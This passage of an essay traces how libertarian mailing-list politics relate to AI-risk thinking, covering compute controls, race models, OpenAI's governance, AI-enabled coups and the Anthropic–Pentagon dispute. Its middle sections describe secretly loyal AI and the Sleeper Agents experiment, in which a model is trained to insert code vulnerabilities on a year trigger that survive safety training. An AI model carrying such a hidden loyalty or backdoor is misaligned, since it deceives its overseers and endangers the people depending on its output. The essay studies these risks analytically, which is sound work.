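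The investor Peter Thiel, who had been an early donor to the Singularity Institute, came to a similar view. He has written that PayPal, which he co-founded, began with the hope of creating a currency free from government control. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times*, he warned that fear of existential risk could lead people to accept a one-world government that controlled every computer and logged every keystroke. He suggested, in Christian terms, that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon.

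Thiel's description fits Bostrom's freedom tag much better than it fits Plan A or MIRI's draft, neither of which would log keystrokes. But his underlying argument, like Caplan's, is about what frightened people will agree to, and a modest inspection agency could grow after its first failure. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, which sells governments software for combining and searching their data, so he is an awkward advocate for this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

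The Foresight Institute, which had offered guidelines in place of Joy's ban, published its alternative to a singleton in *Gaming the Future* (2022), by Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller, a computer scientist who had worked with Drexler on markets inside computers. They argued that trying to create one world authority would be dangerous long before it succeeded, because rivals who expected to lose everything would have a reason to strike first. This is a good reply to anyone who wants one country to impose order by force, and Bostrom had acknowledged the same danger in his note on singletons. They preferred a world with many centres of power that monitor one another and cooperate voluntarily. It is less clear how voluntary cooperation would stop a country that gains by refusing, which is the problem a singleton was supposed to solve.

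Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network built around Szabo's idea of smart contracts, wanted to make defence easier instead. In essays from 2023 and 2025 he called for faster work on technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge, such as air filters against epidemics, secure software and better cryptography. If filtered air can stop an engineered virus from spreading, the police have less reason to watch every amateur biologist. Bostrom accepted that a protective technology would end a vulnerability, but there may not be one for every danger, and nobody has found a good way to protect a city from a nuclear bomb already inside it.

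Unlike Metzger and Thiel, Buterin took the danger from AI seriously enough to propose an emergency limit on computing. He suggested that governments might need to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if making developers and users legally liable for harm proved insufficient. Each large AI chip would contain a component that required new digital signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the three bodies could not punish one company or country by shutting down only its chips. Plan A's critics could ask for the same all-or-nothing design.

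### Proving one thing and hiding the rest

Cryptography may also let inspectors check a data centre without learning its secrets. In a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how this might work for training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on, a short code that reveals nothing about the model but changes if the model does. The company would keep a full record of its training. An inspector would pick chips at random, compare their fingerprints with the record, and rerun short stretches of the training to check that the record was genuine.

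Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a company used 1 per cent of its chips for a forbidden project, a random check of 300 would find at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95, or 95 per cent.

Rerunning part of the training could expose the company's data, so Shavit suggested doing it on machines that both sides trust. The inspectors would learn how large the training run was and whether it followed the rules, without needing to read anybody's conversations.

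Like Chaum's card computer, Shavit's method proves one fact without revealing the rest. It would address much of what Thiel fears, and it would let companies keep their methods secret from competitors. But it works only on chips the inspectors know about, so governments would still have to track chips from the factory. Nobody has yet tried it between hostile states, which would suspect each other of tampering with the hardware. Alexander conceded that the cryptographic controls in Plan A might not be ready in time, in which case governments would have to rely on cruder switches.

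## AI companies as holders of dangerous power

Private companies own most of the chips that these schemes would count. An inspector could discover that a company had trained a larger model than the rules allowed, but not what its owners planned to do with a permitted one. Hibbard had raised the question of owners with Yudkowsky in 2003. In a new debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, Hanson brought up an imaginary company that might take over the world economy.

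### UberTool Corp

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's arguments over whether an AI could improve itself very quickly ("foom"). It opens with a post that Hanson published on 12 November 2008 on the blog they shared. Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists and that a firm named UberTool Corp had found a set of tools that helped to improve one another, so that a better version of each sped up work on the next. The firm would keep its main improvements secret until its costs were so low that it could "enter and dominate most industries".

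Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He compared UberTool with the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed such a set of tools in 1962 and publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team displaced almost nobody. Hanson thought good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, so one team seldom gets ahead of everyone else. He saw no reason a small team of AIs should be different.

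Yudkowsky replied that he would distrust an UberTool Corp that talked about cash flows and return on investment, because people who really believed in the plan would behave differently. He was judging whether the firm was serious, and in the comment as reprinted, he didn't ask whether its shareholders should end up owning most of the economy.

Hanson came closer to that question four days later, when he listed factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. He wrote that anyone who feared a dominant winner should want conditions that narrow the gap, such as information leaks, shared technical standards and firms that own stakes in each other. The list also includes antitrust law, which may have been Yudkowsky's idea, since Hanson revised the list to include many of his suggestions.

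Yudkowsky used "unfriendly" to describe an AI's values and behaviour, and objected when Hanson applied it to a competitor that dominated the others. A mind more powerful than any other could be quite Friendly, he wrote, if it did not kill people or tell them what to do. He focused mostly on self-improvement. He said other people tended to focus on "trust-busting", and listed factors involved in it, such as how well the authorities could monitor a firm and how fast they could act.

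This is strong evidence that Yudkowsky knew about the problem of private dominance and left it to others. But his reason for leaving it applied equally to governments, because if the AI's values decided everything, it hardly mattered who had owned the computer. Hanson took dominance more seriously as a problem but thought it much less likely.

### A race between teams

Yudkowsky had worried in 2001 that humanity might not survive a hundred competing projects. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician at Oxford, modeled such competition with Bostrom and Carl Shulman in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in the model has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

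A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between them. Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by choosing less than *s* − *Δ*, so that is roughly the most it can gain by winning. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two are equal:

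*s* − *Δ* = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = *Δ*/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 60 per cent. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can be completely safe.

Adding teams raises the risk because it shrinks the best team's lead over the second. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that lead averages a third with two teams but only a tenth with nine. With maximum enmity, going from two teams to nine raises the average risk from 67 to 90 per cent. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risks, on average, when they know more about each other's skill.

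Hanson had recommended leaks and smaller gaps between developers as protection against a dominant firm. In this model, the same conditions make an accident more likely. People who mainly fear accidents have a reason to want fewer developers than people who fear domination would want.

The model does not distinguish between companies, universities and armies. It uses a single number, the enmity *e*, to represent everything the winner might do to the losers. A team might have high enmity because it expects a rival to enslave it, or only because it hates to lose. The paper therefore examined how developers compete, but not their role as owners of AI.

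Bostrom wrote more about owners in *Superintelligence*. He considered private, national and international projects, and thought a government might nationalise a private one if it understood what was at stake. He also divided the problem of control in two. A project's sponsor has to make sure that the developers do what the sponsor wants, which Bostrom regarded as a fairly ordinary management problem. The developers then have to make sure that the AI does what they want, and much of the book is about how hard that would be.

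Solving both problems would give the sponsor exactly what he wanted, whether or not anyone else wanted it. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. He suggested that companies promise in advance to share any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year with everyone. A company might well make that promise while such profits seemed very unlikely, but making it pay afterwards could be much harder, and Bostrom offered no very convincing way to do so.

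### The founders of OpenAI and their fear of Google

The fear that one company would control AI helped create OpenAI. Google bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first. They and others announced OpenAI that December as a nonprofit that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

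Two years later the founders applied the same suspicion to themselves. Musk wanted control of a proposed for-profit company, and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever objected. Musk feared that DeepMind's head would create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). They e-mailed him that OpenAI was supposed to prevent such a dictatorship, so it would be a bad idea to adopt a structure that would let Musk become the dictator. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made these e-mails public.

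Scott Alexander criticised the original plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He argued that if everyone could use the latest research, the most careless developer would set the pace. Openness would prevent anyone from gaining too much power by having the only AI, but Alexander thought this benefit was not worth the risk if AI was hard to control. The race model suggests much the same conclusion.

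OpenAI relied on its nonprofit board to hold its executives to the mission. In November 2023 the board used its legal right to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. But the directors could not make anyone work for his replacement. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days.

### Coups with a loyal AI

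*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) directly addressed what powerful people might do with an AI that worked. It assumed that AI systems would be better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computers.

Drexler had noted that even brutal states depend on people, and those people can refuse orders. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. A leader with enough AI could replace such people with systems loyal only to him. Someone could also train an AI to be secretly loyal to them and to behave normally until the time comes to obey them. Or a few senior people in a company or government might keep the strongest AI capabilities to themselves and use them to gain power until they can stage a coup.

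Two experiments provide some evidence about hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The next year, another Anthropic team gave a model a hidden objective and asked four groups of auditors to find it. Three groups succeeded. The fourth, which could not see the model's internal workings or training data, failed. A loyalty that survived for years and directed a coup would be far more complicated than what either team trained into its model, but the experiments suggest that outsiders might not notice one.

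*AI-enabled coups*, a summary by Forethought, the research group that published the report, lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson discussed seizing an existing army, building a private one out of AI-controlled machines, and using AI to dismantle the checks on an elected government. A company would struggle to build a private army unnoticed, since it would need factories and a great deal of equipment. It might do better to supply the government with AI that is secretly loyal to the company.

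Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set and enforce rules against misuse, look for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several other parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading companies more closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Many of these measures depend on the people they are supposed to restrain. Their best reply is that companies and governments can watch each other, and that a single secret loyalty would not make an entire army fail at once if it had several suppliers.

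This work scrutinizes private developers as closely as states and drops Yudkowsky's assumption that nobody able to choose an AI's values would choose them selfishly. Better control over an AI makes someone plotting a coup more dangerous. The plotter must also trust the AI with weapons, so if his control turned out to be imperfect, he would have armed a machine with its own aims.

### Helen Toner and centralised control

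Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, and she lost her seat when he returned. In a 2025 essay, *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI*, she criticised people who shared many of her worries about AI. She borrowed a distinction from Virginia Postrel, a former editor of the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Postrel contrasted "dynamism", which lets people experiment and correct their mistakes, with "stasis", which tries to control how things turn out. Toner thought many popular AI safety proposals favoured stasis, because they would keep powerful AI in a few hands or let some authority decide who could have it.

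Her criticism fits Bostrom's surveillance scheme and, to a lesser extent, MIRI's draft agreement, but not Davidson and his co-authors, who want more suppliers and wider access. It also counts against the idea that early AI risk writers passed on a lasting fear of the state, since she was objecting to too much faith in central authority. The race model helps explain that faith. If every extra team makes an accident more likely, a single supervised project can look safest, even to someone with libertarian instincts.

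### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, a private company founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, refused to let the US government use its AI model, Claude, for domestic mass surveillance. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

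That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

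Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing that AI was not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He objected to surveillance because the law had not caught up with AI. The government could buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could now combine these scattered facts into a full picture of anyone's life.

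This is Chaum's "dossier society" with the state as the customer. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop such purchases, but the Senate did not. Anthropic was offering a form of privacy by contract, which May had preferred to privacy laws. But the people it would protect were not parties to the contract, so they could not enforce it or stop Anthropic from changing its mind.

According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He and Amodei seem to have meant different things by mass surveillance. Anthropic's restriction would have limited the Pentagon very little if the term covers only what the law already forbids. But if it also covers searching purchased records, the Pentagon could obey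 the law and still conduct mass surveillance of Americans.

The Pentagon's stronger argument was about who should decide how the military uses AI. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of its product creates uncertainty in military operations. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's directors. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, asked on television in November who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". Michael said Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports instead that the company had allowed it.

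Amodei called Hegseth's two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. Both can be true, because a product that an army cannot do without is a risk if its maker may withhold it. But Hegseth had also told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, which makes it hard to see why he would need to force Anthropic to sell.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In late March Rita Lin, a California judge, blocked the measures before her while the case continued. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the federal appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the other designation.

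On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but found that the government had gone much further to punish a critic. She pointed out that officials had kept negotiating after the announcement and had told the company they were "very close".

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. The law before him concerns the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to disrupt its use. Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but he thought training Claude to refuse tasks was manipulation whatever the motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's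 Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the two rulings are compatible because the statute in Lin's case requires a bad motive and this one, as the majority read it, does not.

The judges also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin found that the limits on military use existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model. Katsas relied on Anthropic's ability to build restrictions into Claude through training. Both descriptions can be true, because Anthropic still trains the next version even if it cannot reach a model already on the military's computers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, and that the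 court thought training and possible updates were enough without it.

The evidence that Claude might fail in an operation was weak. One example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version had refused some requests. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected bad faith or disliked Anthropic's fix. The other example was a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had said that Anthropic never objected to particular operations, which is hard to reconcile with the appeals court's account.

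Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had in mind sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the label. Michael welcomed the ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

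On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that companies would hesitate to build in safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist them for any safeguard it disliked (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it, because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain.

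The Cypherpunks who opposed privacy laws would see support for half of their argument in this case. They had said that states coerce, while customers can leave a company. Here the customer was a state, which could leave Anthropic but also chose to coerce it. The Cypherpunks would have less to say about Anthropic's own power. Katsas described how the company trains Claude to follow a "constitution" that it wrote itself. Someone who approves of its rule on surveillance might dislike another rule, and a company with different owners could just as easily train its AI to help with surveillance.

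Employees may be a better check on both sides, at least for now. Fortune (2026) reported that while the ultimatum was in effect, more than 100 Google workers asked for similar limits on the military's use of the company's Gemini models. Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Companies have to listen to employees they cannot easily replace, but Davidson and his co-authors worry that AI will make those employees replaceable.

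### Laws and investigations

Governments have begun to inspect AI companies, mainly because of accidents and misuse. A California law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and not punish whistleblowers. It covers some dangers from models that a company uses only internally. But it defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and an AI that escapes control. That definition would probably not cover a chief executive's use of an obedient AI to gain political influence.

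Illinois now has a law on auditing AI developers. The usefulness of any audit depends on what the auditors can see. In Anthropic's experiment, the group that failed to find the hidden objective had about as much access as an ordinary customer. To detect a secret loyalty, auditors would need access to the training data and the model itself, which companies guard closely. They would also need to be able to report their findings to someone other than the chief executive.

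The Federal Trade Commission can demand internal documents from companies. In September 2026 one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The commission also enforces antitrust law, so it could in principle do the trust-busting that Yudkowsky had left to others, although Axios reported that the inquiry was about safety. But the commission is not neutral. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and Anthropic is now under investigation by one part of his administration and in court against another. The inquiry covers the whole industry, so retaliation is a less likely explanation, but a company that had seen Hegseth's ultimatum might still hesitate to refuse the government anything.

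## Did the mailing lists shape the choice of threat?

The last premise of the inheritance claim is that the mailing lists led early AI risk writers to neglect private developers, as Yudkowsky did when he failed to take Hibbard's warning seriously. A changed view or a borrowed argument isn't enough to prove this, because something simpler might explain both.

### The critics' case

The best-known genealogy, by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, groups seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (working to bring about the Singularity), cosmism (spreading minds through the universe), rationalism (the community around LessWrong), effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (giving great weight to people in the distant future). In a 2024 paper, which Gebru's institute introduces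 in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the effort to build artificial general intelligence back to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They argue that this effort harms marginalised groups and centralises power, and that its leaders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

This accusation differs from the inheritance claim. If Gebru and Torres are right, talk of safety protected private developers because it was useful to them, and fear of the state had little to do with it.

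Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* objects that Gebru and Torres put Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen in the same bundle, though the two agree on very little. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop advanced AI, by force if necessary, while Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down would cause deaths and was a form of murder. Shared intellectual ancestry might explain why both men expect AI to transform the world, but it can't explain why only Yudkowsky fears it.

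In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, Max More also proudly listed Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the Extropians. He complained that Silicon Valley had given millions to organisations that grew out of the movement, but only after his own institute had struggled without money. He did not say that either man had learned his politics from the Extropians.

In *Trouble in Libertopia*, Dale Carrico (2004), who had a doctorate in rhetoric, described libertarians who treat a rule against initiating force as an axiom and deduce a whole society from it. Yudkowsky's "non-initiation of suppression" has the same form, and it is the best example of an argument about dangerous technology that sounds as if it came from the Extropians' politics. But the axiom was common among American libertarians, so Yudkowsky could have encountered it almost anywhere.

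In October 2007 Carrico and his readers argued about this in the comments on *The Superlative Summary* (2007). An anonymous defender of AI risk research, who posted as "Utilitarian", agreed that libertarian ideologues were "frustrating and prevalent" among transhumanists. He mentioned Yudkowsky's "youthful mild libertarianism" and said he did not share it. Another reader quoted Peter Voss, an AI developer who credited Ayn Rand's theory of knowledge with inspiring crucial parts of his theory of intelligence. Voss's debt to Rand is well documented, but it concerns how minds work rather than who might misuse one. He had to reject Rand's account of free will because it implied that no machine could think like a person.

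Carrico thought that talk of existential risk encouraged "authoritarian concentrations of police power" and enriched the already rich in the name of defence. He was accusing these writers of helping the state, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that they treated the state as the villain. Utilitarian evidently distrusted both the military and corporations. He wanted an AI project "outside of military or corporate environments", and hoped that published research would make military and corporate projects safer.

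### Chiang's devil

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested that the cause was psychological. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) wrote that technologists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He used Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, but Chiang thought technologists found it plausible because they already knew organisations that grew as fast as possible, destroyed their competitors and never asked whether this was a good idea.

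Chiang did not think the fear was a trick to distract the public. He pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg, who would have gained from such a distraction, was fairly relaxed about AI. His complaint was about attention, since he thought making an AI friendly was more fun to think about than regulating an industry. He was far more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, which avoided antitrust action partly because they did not raise prices for consumers.

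In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander replied that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and that this is no reason to think fusion plants are impossible. He was right that a resemblance between companies and the feared AI does not make the AI less dangerous. If anything, it makes the danger easier to believe, since companies employ people with consciences and a machine might not have one. But his reply does not settle whether Chiang had correctly explained why people worried about AI and not about companies.

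Chiang's explanation fits Musk better than the writers before him. *Creating Friendly AI* had already discussed an AI that turns the solar system into computers to solve a mathematical problem, an example from MIT professor Marvin Minsky, and that AI isn't trying to increase market share. Chiang had suggested, as a harmless alternative, that a superintelligence might just as well be a mathematician who spends all its time on abstract theorems. But Minsky's version is as deadly as the strawberry picker, because a mathematician with no other interests would also try to get as much computing power as it could.

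### Books, people and money

Members of both lists read Vernor Vinge. In his novella *True Names* (1981), hackers hide their identities from a government that would force them to work for it, and the enemy they meet online turns out to be a security program that a government agency had left running by mistake. May recommended the story to the Cypherpunks and wrote an essay on crypto anarchy for a later edition. Yudkowsky has said that a passage elsewhere in the collection *True Names and Other Dangers* first persuaded him to devote himself to the Singularity. This shared reading is poor evidence of shared politics, because May found in the book a reason to hide from the state and Yudkowsky found a reason to build a mind.

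The best evidence about individuals comes from Wei Dai, and it mostly goes against the inheritance claim. In a 2012 LessWrong essay, *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, he explained that he had taken up cryptography partly because of another Vinge novel, *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which a malevolent superintelligence takes over whole civilisations through their computers. He wanted to make computers harder for such an intelligence to attack. Studying cryptography then led him to the Cypherpunks, so his fear of AI came before his involvement with the list and helped bring it about.

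Dai later wrote that he had become "somewhat disillusioned with cryptoanarchy" by the time he finished describing b-money in 1998, about a year after his first thread on the Extropians list and two years before the Singularity Institute existed. He is the clearest example of someone whose politics changed during these years, and he moved away from May's views.

The 2012 essay opened with a quotation from Szabo, who thought the only useful questions about AI concerned computer security and that "the rest is BS". Dai noted that he and Szabo had studied computer science at the same university, shared an interest in economics and invented similar kinds of digital money. Dai had once agreed with Szabo about security, but changed his mind because attackers seemed to have the advantage in every field except cryptography, and because secure computers would not ensure that the future was good. Their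 disagreement is evidence that the lists' politics did not determine what people thought about AI.

Peter Thiel's money arrived too late to shape the institute's first ideas. Yudkowsky wrote his case against regulation in 2000 and 2001, several years before Thiel became a donor. In an abstract for the journal *Zygon*, the sociologist James Hughes describes one group of transhumanists as "libertarian utopians funded by billionaire Peter Thiel", but the funding doesn't show that Thiel chose their opinions. The institute later campaigned for the kind of international control over computing that Thiel regards as a path to tyranny, so any influence his money had didn't last.

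He may have had more effect on who built AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met him through the Singularity Summit, a conference he helped the institute start, and his venture fund invested early in their company, DeepMind. The introduction is some evidence that people around the institute were comfortable with private developers, since a movement that saw private laboratories as a danger in themselves would probably not have introduced their founders to investors. But in 2010 it was also very hard to raise money for such research anywhere else.

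### What the surveys found

Many readers followed Yudkowsky from SL4 to Overcoming Bias, the blog he shared with Hanson, and from there to LessWrong. If newcomers to these forums absorbed the Extropians' politics along with their interest in AI, libertarians should have stayed dominant.

The earliest figures are in Hughes (2002), *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*. This Hughes is not Eric Hughes, who helped found the Cypherpunks. In a poll of the Extropians list from February and March 2002, 56 per cent called themselves libertarian or anarchist. A copy of the paper with footnotes, *The Politics of Transhumanism*, adds that 18 per cent were liberal or left-wing in the American sense, 5 per cent conservative or moderate, 7 per cent apolitical and 15 per cent something else. *The Extropian Creed* had claimed that the vast majority wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. The poll does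 not support that claim for 2002, since the 56 per cent includes ordinary libertarians who would keep courts and an army.

Bostrom helped to found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 as a broader alternative to More's institute, and its members were quite different. In *Politics of the WTA*, Hughes (2006) reported the results of two surveys to answer a charge that the association was socialist. The table combines his categories, and also those LessWrong used.

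| Group and year | Respondents | Libertarian | Liberal or left-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians list, 2002 | Not given | 56% (with anarchists) | 18% |
| World Transhumanist Association, 2003 | Not given | 23% | 35% |
| World Transhumanist Association, 2005 | Not given | 22% | 38% |
| LessWrong, 2009 | 166 | 45% | 51% |
| LessWrong, 2011 | 1,090 | 32% | 62% |
| LessWrong, 2014 | 1,503 | 25% | 67% |

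Between the first two LessWrong surveys (*Survey Results* and *2011 Survey Results*), the number of libertarians rose more than fourfold while their share of respondents fell by over a quarter. The newcomers seem to have brought their own politics with them. Some of the fall may be due to wording, since the 2011 survey's examples made clear that "libertarian" meant the free-market kind, so libertarian socialists had to choose another answer.

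Even 25 per cent is high, since the Pew Research Center found in 2014 that about 11 per cent of Americans called themselves libertarian and knew what the word meant. But by then two-thirds of the people answering LessWrong's survey were liberals or social democrats. The site's writers were still worried mostly about misaligned AI, not about companies, so libertarian readers alone cannot explain that focus.

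Belief in the Singularity does not depend on libertarian politics either. In 2013 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Hughes ran, surveyed its readers and got more than 400 replies. According to IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, 58 per cent of the radical leftists supported singularitarianism, compared with 45 per cent of everyone else. Hughes suggested that the idea of a sudden break leading to a new society had long appealed to revolutionaries.

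These figures also count against a remark by Carrico. In *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009), he said that transhumanists who wanted a guaranteed basic income were a tiny minority, and that the movement's many market libertarians would attack the idea as "evil socialism". Libertarians were outnumbered in Hughes's association, although they may well have been more vocal. Hughes was a democratic socialist and had his own reasons for describing the movement as diverse.

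The respondents all chose to take part, and most of them never wrote about AI risk, so the surveys describe the audience better than they describe the authors. The surveys also record opinions at one moment and don't show where anyone got them.

### Eight people compared

The authors have to be compared individually. In this table, a dash means that the person has made no clear public statement.

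| Person | The state, in the 1990s | AI risk, later | Surveillance, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Wanted cryptography to make much of it unworkable | No known work on it | Still opposed; attacked identity checks on cryptocurrency users in 2018 |
| Szabo | Wanted contracts that relied less on law enforcement | Dismissed it, apart from computer security | Prefers systems that need fewer trusted intermediaries |
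| Metzger | Libertarian; opposed controls on encryption | Campaigns against restrictive AI laws | Thinks a worldwide halt would need a police state |
| Finney | Wanted encryption to protect people from governments and companies | Found it plausible but doubted the dates | Would not rule out police for AI research |
| Dai | Fascinated by crypto anarchy, then disillusioned | Writes about it extensively | – |
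| Hanson | Wanted police to pay the real cost of wiretaps | Doubts that one AI will suddenly take over | Warns against relying on global governance |
| Bostrom | No known hostility | Helped to establish the subject | Thinks very extensive surveillance may be necessary |
| Yudkowsky | Supported Libertarians; expected regulators to do harm | Expects AI to kill everyone unless governments stop it | Wants governments to track AI chips |

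May, Szabo and Metzger were the most committed opponents of the state, and none of them went on to work on preventing an AI catastrophe. Szabo thought specialised programs would easily beat any general intelligence in the marketplace. Max More also stayed outside the field. Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More now doubts whether today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

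This pattern may arise because someone who hopes that technology will put people beyond the reach of any authority has a strong motive to doubt a danger that only an authority might be able to stop. The influence may also have run the other way, with people who came to fear a single powerful AI losing interest in crypto anarchy because it offered no protection. Dai's history fits this second explanation fairly well. Both explanations are only suggestions, because they rest on eight people, all chosen because they became well known.

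Bostrom does not seem to have started out as a libertarian. The Transhumanist Declaration and the FAQ that he helped write in 1998 and 1999 supported no party. They warned that a disaster or war involving advanced technology could make intelligent life extinct, and advised societies that disliked the inequalities such technology caused to redistribute wealth through taxes and free services. They also favoured extending the rule of law internationally. Hughes contrasted these views with those of the Extropians, who he thought generally dismissed talk of catastrophe. His description fits More's Principles but is too sweeping, since Evans and Leitl had argued about catastrophe at length on the Extropians list.

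Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI but kept most of his other politics. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) he still blamed American drug regulation, among other things, for the deaths of infants who could not get a safer kind of intravenous food. He now supports a treaty on AI because he thinks a mistake with AI would kill everyone, whereas people can recover from mistakes with most other technologies. A libertarian can make that exception and remain a libertarian, and Yudkowsky made a similar one for nanotechnology in 1999.

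### An argument that leaves out the builder

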